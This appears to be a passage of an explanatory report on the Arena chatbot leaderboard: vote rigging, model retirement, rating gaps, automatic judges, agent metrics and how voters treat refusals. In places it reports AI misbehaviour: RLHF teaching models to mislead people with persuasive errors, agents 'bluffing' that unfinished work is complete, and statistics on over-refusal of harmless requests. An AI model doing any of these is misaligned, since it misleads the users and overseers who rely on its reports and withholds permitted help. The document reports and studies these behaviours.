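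To find out how useful Arena data is, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% at the 30% share and 49.9% at the 70% share. On the MMLU exam, the two versions trained on Arena data scored slightly lower (64.4% and 65.9%) than the version trained without it (66.5%).

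The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% equals about 200 points on Arena's scale, but probably overstates what a leading developer could gain. An AI model rather than people judged the answers, and large companies already have many conversations from their own chatbots. The experiment still shows that a model can improve greatly on Arena's kind of prompt without any increase in its knowledge.

Old prompts are useful partly because some of them recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

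Finally, the researchers criticize how Arena retires models. By their count, 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena had listed only 47 as retired. The share was slightly higher among open-weight models (88%) than among proprietary ones (80%).

Retiring a model can distort ratings if the prompts change afterwards. Singh and colleagues simulated battles among four models. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% of the time on another. The battles began mostly with the first kind and shifted to the second. Retiring D halfway through changed the final ranking, because D's results then came almost entirely from tasks that suited B. The simulated shift was extreme, and the effect on Arena is probably much smaller.

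They also warn that retiring models could split the leaderboard into groups with no shared opponents, which would make it meaningless to compare ratings between groups. But they showed this only in a simulation and did not find such a split in Arena's data.

### Arena's reply and its later rules

Arena disputed the claim of favouritism. It wrote that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had room for. It said that large companies submitted more because they built more models, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025. Arena also said that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. The weights in the fit are meant to keep this uneven sampling from biasing the ratings, but they don't reduce the extra data that those models' developers receive.

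Arena objected that the researchers had put the share of open models at 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. The lower figure leaves out models such as Llama, whose parameters are public but whose training data and code are not. With those models included, the share in the paper's full figures is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena has since changed several rules. It now keeps a public list of retired models. Since September 2025, it has also labelled a rating "preliminary" if the developer tested the model anonymously before release, and the label stays until the model has enough new votes. Arena had promised in its reply to require 2,000 new votes, but the current rules do not specify a number. New votes help because the luck affects only the old ones. If luck added 10 points to a model's rating from its first 4,000 votes, 4,000 new votes would reduce this to 5 points on average, and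 36,000 new votes would reduce it to 1.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also addresses the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a rating to appear at launch, before the official release, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the right one.

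Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by limiting private variants, for example to three at a time per developer, and publishing every variant's score. Arena still sets no fixed limit. Once it starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test or hide the score, but it still reports the results of anonymous tests only to the developer, who can withdraw a model before the test is complete. A reader who sees a new model in first place therefore cannot tell whether the developer tested only that model or chose the best of 27 variants.

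### False votes

People can also rig the votes directly. They first have to work out which model wrote each answer, by asking it or recognising its style. They can then vote for the model they want to promote. Researchers found that hundreds of these false votes could be enough to change a model's rank.

This is consistent with the fact that deleting a few votes can change the order at the top. A false loss lowers a model's rating by about as much as deleting a win does, so about 85 false losses would have erased Carbon's lead over Argon in November 2026. Closing the gap by raising Argon's rating would have taken about 550 false wins, because Argon had more than six times as many votes as Carbon.

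However, an attacker can't choose which models appear. If 100 models were equally likely to appear, Carbon would be in one battle out of 50, so casting 85 false votes against it would take about 4,250 battles. Showing new and leading models more often reduces the number of battles needed to attack them. The attacker can also use some of the battles without Carbon, because a vote for or against one of its rivals can change the ranking.

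Arena's defences make it harder to collect so many votes. Singh and colleagues list a test that screens out automated visitors, limits on the number of votes from one network address, and software that looks for malicious users. The filter for conversations that ask for a model's name also helps. In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently to all votes, and the rankings barely changed. That is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about attackers who vote normally most of the time.

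A developer can still recognise its own model. Arena tells developers when a test begins and which code name their model has, and Singh and colleagues note that this could make manipulation easier. They didn't look for such cases, because Arena removes suspicious votes before releasing its data.

### Who pays Arena

Arena has built a large business selling evaluations, partly to companies it ranks. Its service, AI Evaluations, launched in September 2025 and gives customers a detailed analysis of how their models perform with Arena's users. By June 2026, annualised revenue had passed $100 million, according to Angelopoulos in *$100M in eight months*. It had been $30 million in December, The Next Web (2026) reported, and customers pay for what they use instead of a fixed subscription. In the podcast episode *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, TechCrunch asked the founders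 whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was a conflict of interest.

When it launched the service, LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method regardless of commercial interest, to keep the leaderboard free, and to offer flexible pricing to non-profits and developers of open-weight models. Outsiders can check the calculation with the public code, but they can't check all the data behind it because Arena releases only some of its votes.

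A company that buys the service can probably raise its rating without special treatment, because the service is meant to show developers where their models are weak with Arena's users and help them improve. Some of the resulting gap may be an improvement that people would notice anywhere, and some may come from knowing Arena's voters better than a competitor does.

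## Do rating gaps predict differences on hard tasks?

A hard task is one that current models often fail and that has a checkable result, such as an olympiad problem with a known answer or a program that has to run. Arena's voters have no answer key, so a model that is better at hard tasks gains rating points only if voters notice that its answers are better.

Suppose model A solves 80% of hard tasks and model B solves 40%, independently. In 100 battles on such tasks, A alone is right in 48 and B alone in 8. In the other 44, both are right or both are wrong, and voters split evenly. If voters always pick the correct answer when there is only one, A wins 48 + 22 = 70 battles, a rating lead of 147 points. If they pick it only 60% of the time, A wins 54 and leads by 28 points.

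In general, if r is the chance that voters pick the only correct answer:

A's expected score = ½ + (r − ½) × (A's success rate − B's success rate)

| r | A's expected score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 147 |
| 80% | 62% | 85 |
| 60% | 54% | 28 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 46% | −28 |

At 50%, voters are guessing and the gap disappears. Below 50%, wrong answers are more persuasive than right ones, and the better model falls behind. (The formula also holds when the two models tend to fail the same tasks, because only the difference between their success rates matters.)

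This makes it hard to infer a difference in success rates from a rating gap. In the table from IT之家, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 24 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 53.4%. If every prompt were a hard task, that score would fit a 7-point difference in success rates if voters always recognised the correct answer, and a 34-point difference if they recognised it 60% of the time.

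Hard tasks are also only part of the prompt mix, which dilutes the gap, as with the spreadsheet prompts. If one prompt in ten is a hard task and the models are equal on the rest, A's 28-point lead shrinks to 3 points. Detecting that would take about 103,000 votes for each model.

### How often voters miss errors

In 2024, Berkeley graduate students rechecked Arena votes and found factual errors that voters had overlooked. But today's models make less obvious mistakes.

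Training may also make errors harder to spot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, so it rewards persuasive errors that people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues raise this concern in the title of their 2025 conference paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), which studies whether models disclose failures, cites that paper.

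*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured satisfaction and misleading language before and after this kind of training. Afterwards, evaluators gave more than 80% of the model's responses the top rating of 5, an increase of 48%. On a test about political neutrality, weasel words became about 9.8% more frequent, empty rhetoric 6.1%, unverified claims 4.2%, and paltering (misleading people with true statements) 4.1%. All four also rose substantially on a second test. These results show that ratings can rise while answers become less trustworthy. They don't prove that evaluators liked the misleading language itself, since the training also changed other things about the answers.

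The most direct evidence about Arena comes from its own fact-checking project. Arena randomly sampled about 130,000 text battles and extracted over 1.3 million claims checkable on the web. Search agents then estimated the probability that each claim was true. Arena counted the answer with the higher average probability as the winner of each battle and used these results to give each model a second rating, for factuality. The factuality ratings had a weak positive correlation with the ratings from votes, and Arena called the two signals "largely orthogonal".

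About 87% of the claims were true, and answers contained five on average. If errors were independent, half of the answers with five claims would contain at least one false one. Errors probably cluster in particular answers, so the real share is likely lower, but voters still have many chances to miss a false statement.

The weak correlation doesn't mean that voters ignore errors. An answer with 20 true claims and one false one averages about 95%, so it loses the factuality comparison to an answer with a single true claim, but a voter could see the error and still reasonably prefer the longer answer. An answer that makes no claims even beats one whose claims are mostly false. For this reason, Arena combines votes and factuality results in an optional leaderboard, with a default weight of 25% on factuality. As that weight increases, OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models rise or hold steady, while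 Anthropic's and Google's fall or hold steady.

Voters may be especially likely to miss an error that comes from their own question. Peter Gostev, who works at Arena, wrote about 155 nonsensical questions to see whether models would object. One asked how much of the variation in a team's software release frequency is due to its indentation style and how much to the length of its variable names. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) reports that the latest Claude models were best at rejecting such questions, while the GPT and Gemini models went along with them about half the time. More reasoning sometimes made the results worse. GPT-5.4 would question the premise in one line and then write many paragraphs trying to answer anyway.

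Google's newer Gemini models took the top three places on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. They may do better on Gostev's questions than the versions he tested, but we can't tell from their ratings, because a voter who doesn't realise that a question is nonsense could easily prefer the model that answers it.

### Correlations with benchmarks

Even with these errors, ratings and benchmark scores usually agree on which models are better overall. A correlation of 1 means two measures agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

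In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 benchmarks and used factor analysis to reduce the results to eight underlying skills, such as following instructions and graduate-level reasoning. For the 13 models they compared with Arena, the average skill score correlated with the Arena rating at about 0.86. A narrow set of tasks accounted for most of the agreement.

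In 2026, ratings on the French leaderboard Compar:IA had a similar correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, 0.72 across 38 models. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. Overall, votes therefore agree with benchmarks about as well as benchmarks agree with each other.

The agreement varies a lot between tasks. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each had six days to turn the same base model into a chatbot. The researchers tested the ten chatbots on 20 benchmarks and ran blind battles between them on their own site in October 2026. Because all the chatbots started from the same base model, the results don't simply reflect the difference between old and new models.

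| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat answers, marked by an AI judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult chat prompts, marked by an AI judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

The overall correlation was 0.73, and controlling for style barely changed it. With only ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be clearly different from zero. The true correlation for AIME could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of mathematical ability on votes.

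A chatbot can do well on hard problems and still rank low in pairwise votes. The chatbot trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 solved 66.7% of the AIME problems but came eighth of ten in the battles. NVIDIA's own chatbot version of the base model solved 21.7% of the problems with its reasoning switched off. The chatbot trained by Muse Spark had learned to reason at great length, which helped on the AIME problems but hurt it in the battles, where the site limited each answer to 2,048 tokens. In 8.6% of its answers, the reasoning used up the whole limit and the site had to prompt it for a final answer.

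In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. With style control, the median chatbot gained 28 rating points relative to NVIDIA's version, which did not change. But the median benchmark improvement was only 2% of the original gap between the base model and NVIDIA's version, and changes in ratings had no clear relation to changes in benchmark scores (correlation of −0.19).

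The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, moving from 207 points behind the reference to 35 behind. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. That may well have been a real improvement for its users, because 61 tokens is often too short for a useful answer. But the 172-point gain is not evidence that the model had become much better at hard tasks.

### Why agreement is weaker among the leaders

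The high correlations mostly come from comparing models of very different strength. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks whose results span a long period tend to show higher correlations. Among models of similar strength, the same amount of disagreement between two measures lowers the correlation much more, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

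If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, the correlation within a narrower group is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all models, and u is the spread of ratings in the narrower group divided by the spread among all models. Suppose the overall correlation is 0.90 and the ratings of all models have a standard deviation of 150 points:

| Standard deviation of ratings in the group | Correlation in the group |
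|---|---|
| 150 | 0.90 |
| 75 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.12 |

The last row matches Arena's top ten in November 2026, whose ratings had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Some of that spread is due to chance, which weakens the correlation further.

Under the same assumptions, if benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a model rated one point higher is expected to score 0.12 percentage points higher. A model's actual score typically differs from its expected score by about 9 percentage points.

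| Rating gap | Expected difference on the benchmark | Chance that the higher-rated model scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 percentage points | 60% |
| 100 | 12 percentage points | 83% |
| 300 | 36 percentage points | 99.8% |

Even with a correlation of 0.90, a 25-point gap predicts which model scores higher on the benchmark only slightly better than chance, while a prediction based on a 300-point gap is almost certain to be right. The exact figures depend on the assumed spreads, but the contrast would remain with any realistic values. Maimon and colleagues describe two models with Arena ratings of 1,322 and 1,316 whose skill profiles differed substantially.

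### Ratings from automatic judges

Collecting votes is slow, so researchers often use a language model to judge the battles instead. If automatic judges could reproduce ratings precisely, they could estimate gaps on hard prompts that attract few votes.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) tested eight judges on 55 models from Arena. Each judge marked both answers on six criteria, including factuality and clarity. When the researchers turned the marks into wins, losses and ties, most judges ordered the models well, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98. But the ratings were wrong by 27.5 to 63.4 points on average.

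The main problem was that the judges made the gaps too wide. Suppose a judge gives A's answer a slightly higher mark than B's on 80 of 100 prompts, while people prefer A on only 56. Counting every small difference as a full win puts A 241 points ahead, although the human votes imply 42. Kargi and Salinas instead convert each difference in marks, s, into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

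A difference of 8 to 2 then counts as a near-certain win, and 9 to 8 as a much weaker one. β sets how quickly the probability approaches 100%, and the researchers estimate it by maximum likelihood. This reduced the average error to 17.9 points.

That is impressive for a cheap test of a new model, but it isn't precise enough to rank the top ten models on the leaderboard, which are within 26 points of each other. An error of that size would move Carbon from first place to fourth, or the tenth-placed model to third.

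Rankings also depend on the choice of judge and opponent. Kargi and Salinas note that Gemini 2.5's win rate on Arena-Hard was 79% with one judge and 49% with another, which moved it from second place to eighth. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) examined tests that compare every model with the same opponent, called an anchor. On average, the resulting rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.48 with Arena's, meaning they put about 74% of pairs in the same order. A very strong or very weak anchor makes nearly every battle one-sided, so the results show little about which of two other models is better.

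Arena's system, AutoEval, is more accurate because Arena can train it on millions of its own votes. A model predicts which answer voters would prefer, and Arena fits ratings to these predictions in the usual way. Arena trained AutoEval on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models that came out later. Its ratings had a rank correlation above 0.98 with ratings from real votes. For pairs of models more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the higher-rated model over 90% of the time, and for pairs more than 15 points apart it always did.

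Even a perfect version of AutoEval would only predict votes. If voters prefer a confident wrong answer, a system trained on their votes should rate it higher too. General-purpose judges may catch some errors that people miss, but they have biases of their own. Arena (2026) reports that they pick their own responses 70% more often than humans pick them.

### The November 2026 leaders on harder work

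Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.2 both had a text rating of 1,503 in IT之家's table for 16 to 22 November 2026. The margin of error on the difference is 9.5 points, so either model's probability of beating the other is almost certainly between 48% and 52%. Voters in ordinary chats seem to find the two about equally good.

Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6 differ much more in web development, where people compare web pages and apps the models built. IT之家 lists Fable 5.2 first with 1,824 points and the tenth model with 1,743. Opus 4.6 is outside the top ten, so if it is still on the leaderboard, Fable 5.2 leads it by at least 81 points, which corresponds to winning at least 61% of their battles.

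| Fable 5.2's lead over | Text | Web development |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | at least 81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −3 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | −24 | 55 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 165 |

Fable 5.2's 15-point lead on text over Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, means it would win 52% of their battles. Its 165-point lead in web development means it would win 72%. Carbon, the leader on text, trails Fable 5.2 in web development by much more than chance would explain.

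The models did not always run at the same effort setting. Fable 5.2 ran at "Max" on text and "xHigh" on web development, while Kimi K3 ran at "Max" on both. Max is normally the higher setting, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain why Fable 5.2's lead is larger in web development. Opus 5.5 ran at "High" on text and "Max" on web development, which could have helped it in web development.

Gaps are wider across the whole top of the web-development leaderboard, where the first ten models span 81 points, compared with 26 on text. One likely reason is that people can open an app and see whether it works, so r is much higher than for an essay with a false claim in it. Another is that building an app is harder than answering a typical chat message, so models differ more in how often they succeed. The order also changes quickly. *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* reports that Kimi K3 was first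 in web development when it came out in mid-2026. By late November it was 22nd.

Tests without Arena's voters show differences that the text ratings hide as well. Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by only 7 points on text, which could easily be chance. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) compares the two on a composite of nine tests and on several separate ones:

| Test | Carbon | Argon |
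|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests | 59 | 50 |
| AA-Briefcase rating, for office-style knowledge work | 1,609 | 1,483 |
| AA-Omniscience, share of questions answered correctly | 58% | 48% |
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | 11% | 4% |

Carbon is clearly stronger on most of these tests, but Argon has the lower hallucination rate. A user who needs a model to admit when it doesn't know something might therefore prefer Argon.

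The order can also reverse. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Carbon by 45 points on Arena's text leaderboard but led it by 69 on AA-Briefcase, where it was rated 1,678. Meta's Muse Wonder also trailed Carbon on text and led it on AA-Briefcase. Someone choosing a model for long reports and presentations from the text ratings alone would have picked the wrong one in both pairs.

### Expert and hard prompts

Arena also publishes separate ratings for harder prompts. According to Local AI Master, an unofficial guide, "Hard Prompts" covers the hardest third of prompts and "Expert" covers the hardest 5.5%. Arena launched the Expert category in November 2025 for the hardest prompts from expert users.

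Gaps between particular models can be far larger on expert prompts. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compared general and expert ratings for 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed Grok 4.1 by 5 points in the general ratings (1,460 to 1,465) but led it by 105 points on expert prompts (1,545 to 1,440), which corresponds to winning 65% of battles.

Arena picked that pair because it shows a large change, and most models' ratings change less. The 42 "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while the 97 others lost a median of 9. Older models such as GPT-4o, whose versions dropped 29 to 39 points, tended to lose the most. Google's small Gemma models dropped 33 to 70 points.

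Extended thinking seems to matter less in everyday chats. For its leaderboard, Scale AI occasionally asks people to compare an answer from the model they are using with one from another model. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* found that models with extended thinking did not consistently beat the versions without it in these votes. This may be because most chat prompts are easy enough that extra reasoning rarely changes the answer.

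Expert ratings are a better guide to hard tasks than overall ratings, but they need many votes. If 5.5% of Carbon's 4,262 votes came from expert prompts, it would have about 234 expert votes, and its expert rating would have a margin of error of about 45 points. With the same share of its 84,188 votes, Opus 4.6 would have a margin of about 10 points. Large chance errors also exaggerate the spread of a category's ratings, so a wider gap on expert prompts doesn't always mean a larger difference in ability.

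The category changes both the prompts and the voters, and either could widen the gaps. Researchers can separate the two effects by showing the same answers to different people. *Whose Gold?* (2026) did this with 10,461 comparisons of answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. The experts preferred the opposite answer to the crowdworkers in 29.8% of the comparisons, yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order.

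Expertise therefore changed many individual verdicts but didn't change the averages enough to reorder the six models. On a leaderboard with ten models, the same amount of disagreement would have an 86% chance of changing the order. Arena's top ten models are rated so closely that replacing its voters with experts would very probably reorder them.

When professionals judge work from their own field, their ranking can differ much more from Arena's, as it did when advertising and marketing professionals compared campaign ideas. A well-measured rating gap on general prompts may therefore not hold for a specific job.

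### Measuring agents without votes

Comparing two answers side by side works poorly for agents, which are models that use tools to complete long tasks. A session can take hours, and few people would do the same job twice to compare the results. In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, which assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens.

The random assignment makes the comparison fair, because each model gets a similar mix of users and tasks on average. For a given outcome, Arena estimates a model's effect as:

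net improvement = average outcome with this model − average outcome with a model drawn at random

For example, if users approve 60% of one model's tasks and 45% of tasks overall, its net improvement is 15 percentage points. Sessions count for more if they are recent or if the model was unlikely to be assigned to them.

The first version averaged five signals. Three came from users: whether they marked the task as a success, whether they praised the work more than they complained, and whether the agent fixed mistakes when they corrected it. The other two, from the agent's environment, were how quickly it recovered from a failed command and whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

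The environment signals don't depend on anyone noticing an error, since a command fails whether or not the user is watching. The user signals still depend on people noticing, but they often find out whether the work is any good when they try to use it. Some errors remain hidden. Arena found that agents occasionally leave part of a job undone and present it as complete, which it calls "bluffing", and it now has a separate leaderboard for such failures.

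In IT之家's table, Fable 5.2 had a net improvement of 27.4% (± 3.0), Claude Opus 5.5 had 19.1% and Gemini 4 Neon had 18.3%. If the other two have intervals of similar width, Fable 5.2's lead is too large to be due to chance. But on text, Fable 5.2 was 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and 10 behind Gemini 4 Neon. GPT-6.2 Astra was seventh on the agent list and fifth in web development, but outside the top ten on text.

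Net improvement percentages can't be converted into rating points, so it isn't possible to say exactly how much wider the gaps are. The gaps also depend on which signals Arena includes. Fable 5.2 led Neon by 9.2 percentage points on the average of all signals but by only 3.9 on tasks that users confirmed as successful.

An agent's score may change between months because Arena has redefined a signal. The original measures of how well agents respond to corrections and recover from failed commands gave no credit to models that made no mistakes. Arena fixed the first measure in September 2026 and the second in October, and many models' scores on the second shifted. In November, it dropped the signal for calls to imaginary tools because leading models now rarely make them, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026).

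### Work without an answer key

Benchmarks, unlike votes, can heavily penalize formatting errors that a person reading the answers would hardly care about. In the *RSI Arena* experiment, one chatbot scored only 2.3% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test, far below random guessing, because it left out the required line "Answer: X" in 1,504 of 1,584 responses. Another scored 2.6 on a test of long documents because most of its answers lacked a required prefix.

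Most questions people ask also have no single correct answer. Of the questions that Huang, Wang and colleagues could sort into categories, 18% asked for analysis, 15% for an explanation and 12% for advice. Only 12% were about mathematics, so it isn't surprising that scores on competition problems predicted the votes poorly. The votes are probably more relevant than the AIME score to someone who wants help with a difficult email.

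Votes are also useful for evaluating agents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, built a site where people compare two agents that operate a computer. They argue that fixed tests cover a narrow range of tasks, can leak into training data, and give results that differ substantially from how agents perform for real users. Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica, who co-wrote the paper, are also founders of Arena.

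Another advantage is that pairwise votes have no maximum score. Once models solve every question in a benchmark, they all get the same score, but people can still prefer one good answer to another. "Both are bad" votes add some information about absolute quality. In battles between the top 25 models, Gostev found that their share fell from 17–20% before reasoning models appeared to about 9% in early 2026. For expert software prompts, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. It fell less in medicine, finance and law. These figures cover real requests in fields where writing an answer key would be difficult, although the requests changed over the period.

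Games are an example of work that is easier to judge than to specify. When Gostev tried to build games with language models, the results ran but were incoherent, dull and too easy. He knew of no strong benchmark that would have detected these flaws, though a player can usually notice them within minutes. On 24 November 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for 3D games, worlds and simulations that ranks models by votes on the finished product.

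## How do voters treat refusals?

Sometimes a model declines a prompt, and the voter sees a refusal next to the other model's answer. A refusal can have four quite different causes:

| What happens | Example |
|---|---|
| The model refuses a harmful request | A user asks how to break into someone else's computer |
| The model refuses a harmless request (over-refusal) | A programmer asks how to kill a frozen program |
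| The model is unable to answer | A user asks for today's gold price, and the model has no live data |
| The provider's filter blocks the prompt | A separate program stops the prompt before the model can reply |

Filters can account for a large share of refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tests several models on 7,664 prompts from public collections of harmful, controversial and harmless requests. Claude Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, and its provider's filter blocked another 794 prompts. The collections label 517 of those blocked prompts as benign. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 blocks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had none on its inputs. Many of the prompts come from collections built to test refusals, so the rates on Arena are surely much lower.

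Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that companies' web interfaces consistently moderate more strictly than their APIs, which let other software use the models. Arena probably reaches most proprietary models through APIs, so its voters may be blocked less often than people who use the same models in the companies' own apps.

### Refusals in Arena's votes

The main evidence on how voters react to refusals comes from *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025). The study analyzed the 49,938 battles with a single prompt and two answers from the public set of 57,477 Arena votes. Deleting two votes from that full set can change which model ranks first.

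Pasch classed an answer as an ethical refusal if it declined the task for reasons of safety, law or morality, and as a technical refusal if it declined because of the model's own limits. An answer that mentioned one of these concerns but still attempted the task was a disclaimer. If an answer gave both kinds of reason, he counted it as ethical.

To classify answers at this scale, he searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", labelled 3,500 answers from the matching battles by hand, and trained a small language model on the labels. The model sorted answers into five categories and was right for 88% of those in a held-out test set. The last column below counts a tie as half a win.

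| Type of answer | Share of answers | Wins | Losses | Ties | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | 51.5% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 52.0% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 45.5% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 35.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 28.5% |

Ethical refusals won 8% of their battles. Many battles were ties, probably including some in which both models refused. When the opponent gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%.

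Models that refuse often might also be worse in other ways, so Pasch ran a regression that controls for both models, the type of answer the opponent gave, and the answers' length and similarity to the prompt. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 32. If a tie counts as half a win, an ethical refusal lowers the expected score by about 35 points and a technical refusal lowers it by about 19.

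These battles are old, and newer models word their refusals differently. In the *Door-in-the-Face* test, a search for typical opening phrases found refusals in 7.0% of Opus 5's answers, while a judge that assessed the outcomes found 11.5%. For GPT-5 mini, the search found 32.8% and the judge 20.9%, because it often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Pasch's classifier uses more than the opening, but he trained it on answers he had selected by such phrases. Anyone repeating the study with current models would need to retrain it.

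### What softened the penalty

An increase of one standard deviation in the length of an ethical refusal raised its win rate by 9 percentage points, possibly because longer refusals more often include an explanation or an alternative. Similarity to the user's prompt, a rough sign that the refusal addressed the request, added 1.6 points.

Pasch ran every prompt that had drawn an ethical refusal through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and help with crime. Refusals did better on flagged prompts, where they won 11% of battles and lost 43%, than on the others, where they won 7% and lost 55%. They won 15% of battles when the prompt asked for help with illegal acts.

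Part of this difference may come from ties rather than from voters accepting the refusal. On a clearly dangerous prompt, the other model is more likely to refuse too, which turns a loss into a tie, and these figures don't adjust for that. Some categories are also very small. The highest win rate, 17% for hate speech, comes from 41 refusals, or about seven wins.

A moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. Pasch mentions light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games as examples. Such tools miss some harmful requests, so not all of these refusals were over-refusals, but many probably were.

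Experiments outside Arena also suggest that the wording of a refusal affects how people judge it. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 participants judged 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Flat refusals drew the most negative reactions. Giving general information without the details needed to act on it cut negative perceptions by more than half.

Explanations help with technical refusals as well. In an experiment described in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. But participants were still more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. If Arena's voters react the same way, a model that refuses a question it can't answer will lose votes to one that makes up an answer.

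### Newer studies

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, also used Arena's votes to estimate how refusals affect which model people choose and whether they make risky requests at all. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which allowed weaker open models to compete for risky prompts. An open model's rating may therefore come partly from requests that stronger models refuse.

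Kireyev (2026), who studied ordinary chats instead of votes in *RAW*, points out that Pasch's study makes no causal adjustment. This is a smaller problem in battles than in most data because both models answer the same prompt, but a refusal can still differ from the other answer in ways the regression doesn't control for.

Because models generate text partly at random, the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev's own method compares how often users sent another message in each case, using logs of 15 models. Of the 13 combinations of model and data source with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue in seven. The effect was largest for the original GPT-4.

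The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on risky prompts, users seemed 8 points more likely to continue after a refusal, although the interval runs from −6 to 22. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who tried the same request again.

Refusals therefore put off some users outside Arena too, but how many depends on the model and its users. The penalty is probably larger in Arena votes, because voters see another model's answer next to the refusal and users in an ordinary chat don't.

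### How automatic judges rate the same refusals

In a companion study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same battles. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time when GPT-4o judged and 27% when Llama did, compared with 8% when voters did.

Those win rates exaggerate the disagreement, because the judges rarely call ties. GPT-4o called a tie for 9% of ordinary answers and voters for 31%. Ethical refusals lost about as often with GPT-4o (50%) as with voters (51%). Counting ties as half a win gives a fairer comparison:

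| Expected score of | Voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 51.5% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Ethical refusals | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Technical refusals | 35.5% | 34.0% | 28.5% |

Both judges are still more lenient than voters towards ethical refusals, but not towards technical ones. Voters dislike ethical refusals most, whereas the judges dislike technical ones most. Pasch suggests that models reward safe behaviour when they act as judges because developers train them to value it, but he did not test this explanation.

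A cautious model will therefore tend to rank higher on a leaderboard that uses a general-purpose judge than on one that uses votes. Arena's AutoEval is trained on votes, so it should penalize refusals, as voters do.

### What refusals cost in rating points

Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A refuses some prompts that B answers. If f is the share of prompts A refuses and w is the share of those battles it still wins, then:

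A's expected score = ½ − f × (½ − w)

If A refuses 1% of prompts and loses 90% of those battles, it scores 49.6% and is rated about 3 points below B. The last column uses Pasch's estimate that an ethical refusal lowers the expected score by 35 percentage points.

| Prompts A refuses | A's score if it loses 90% of them | Rating points lost | Points lost with Pasch's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.6% | 3 | 2 |
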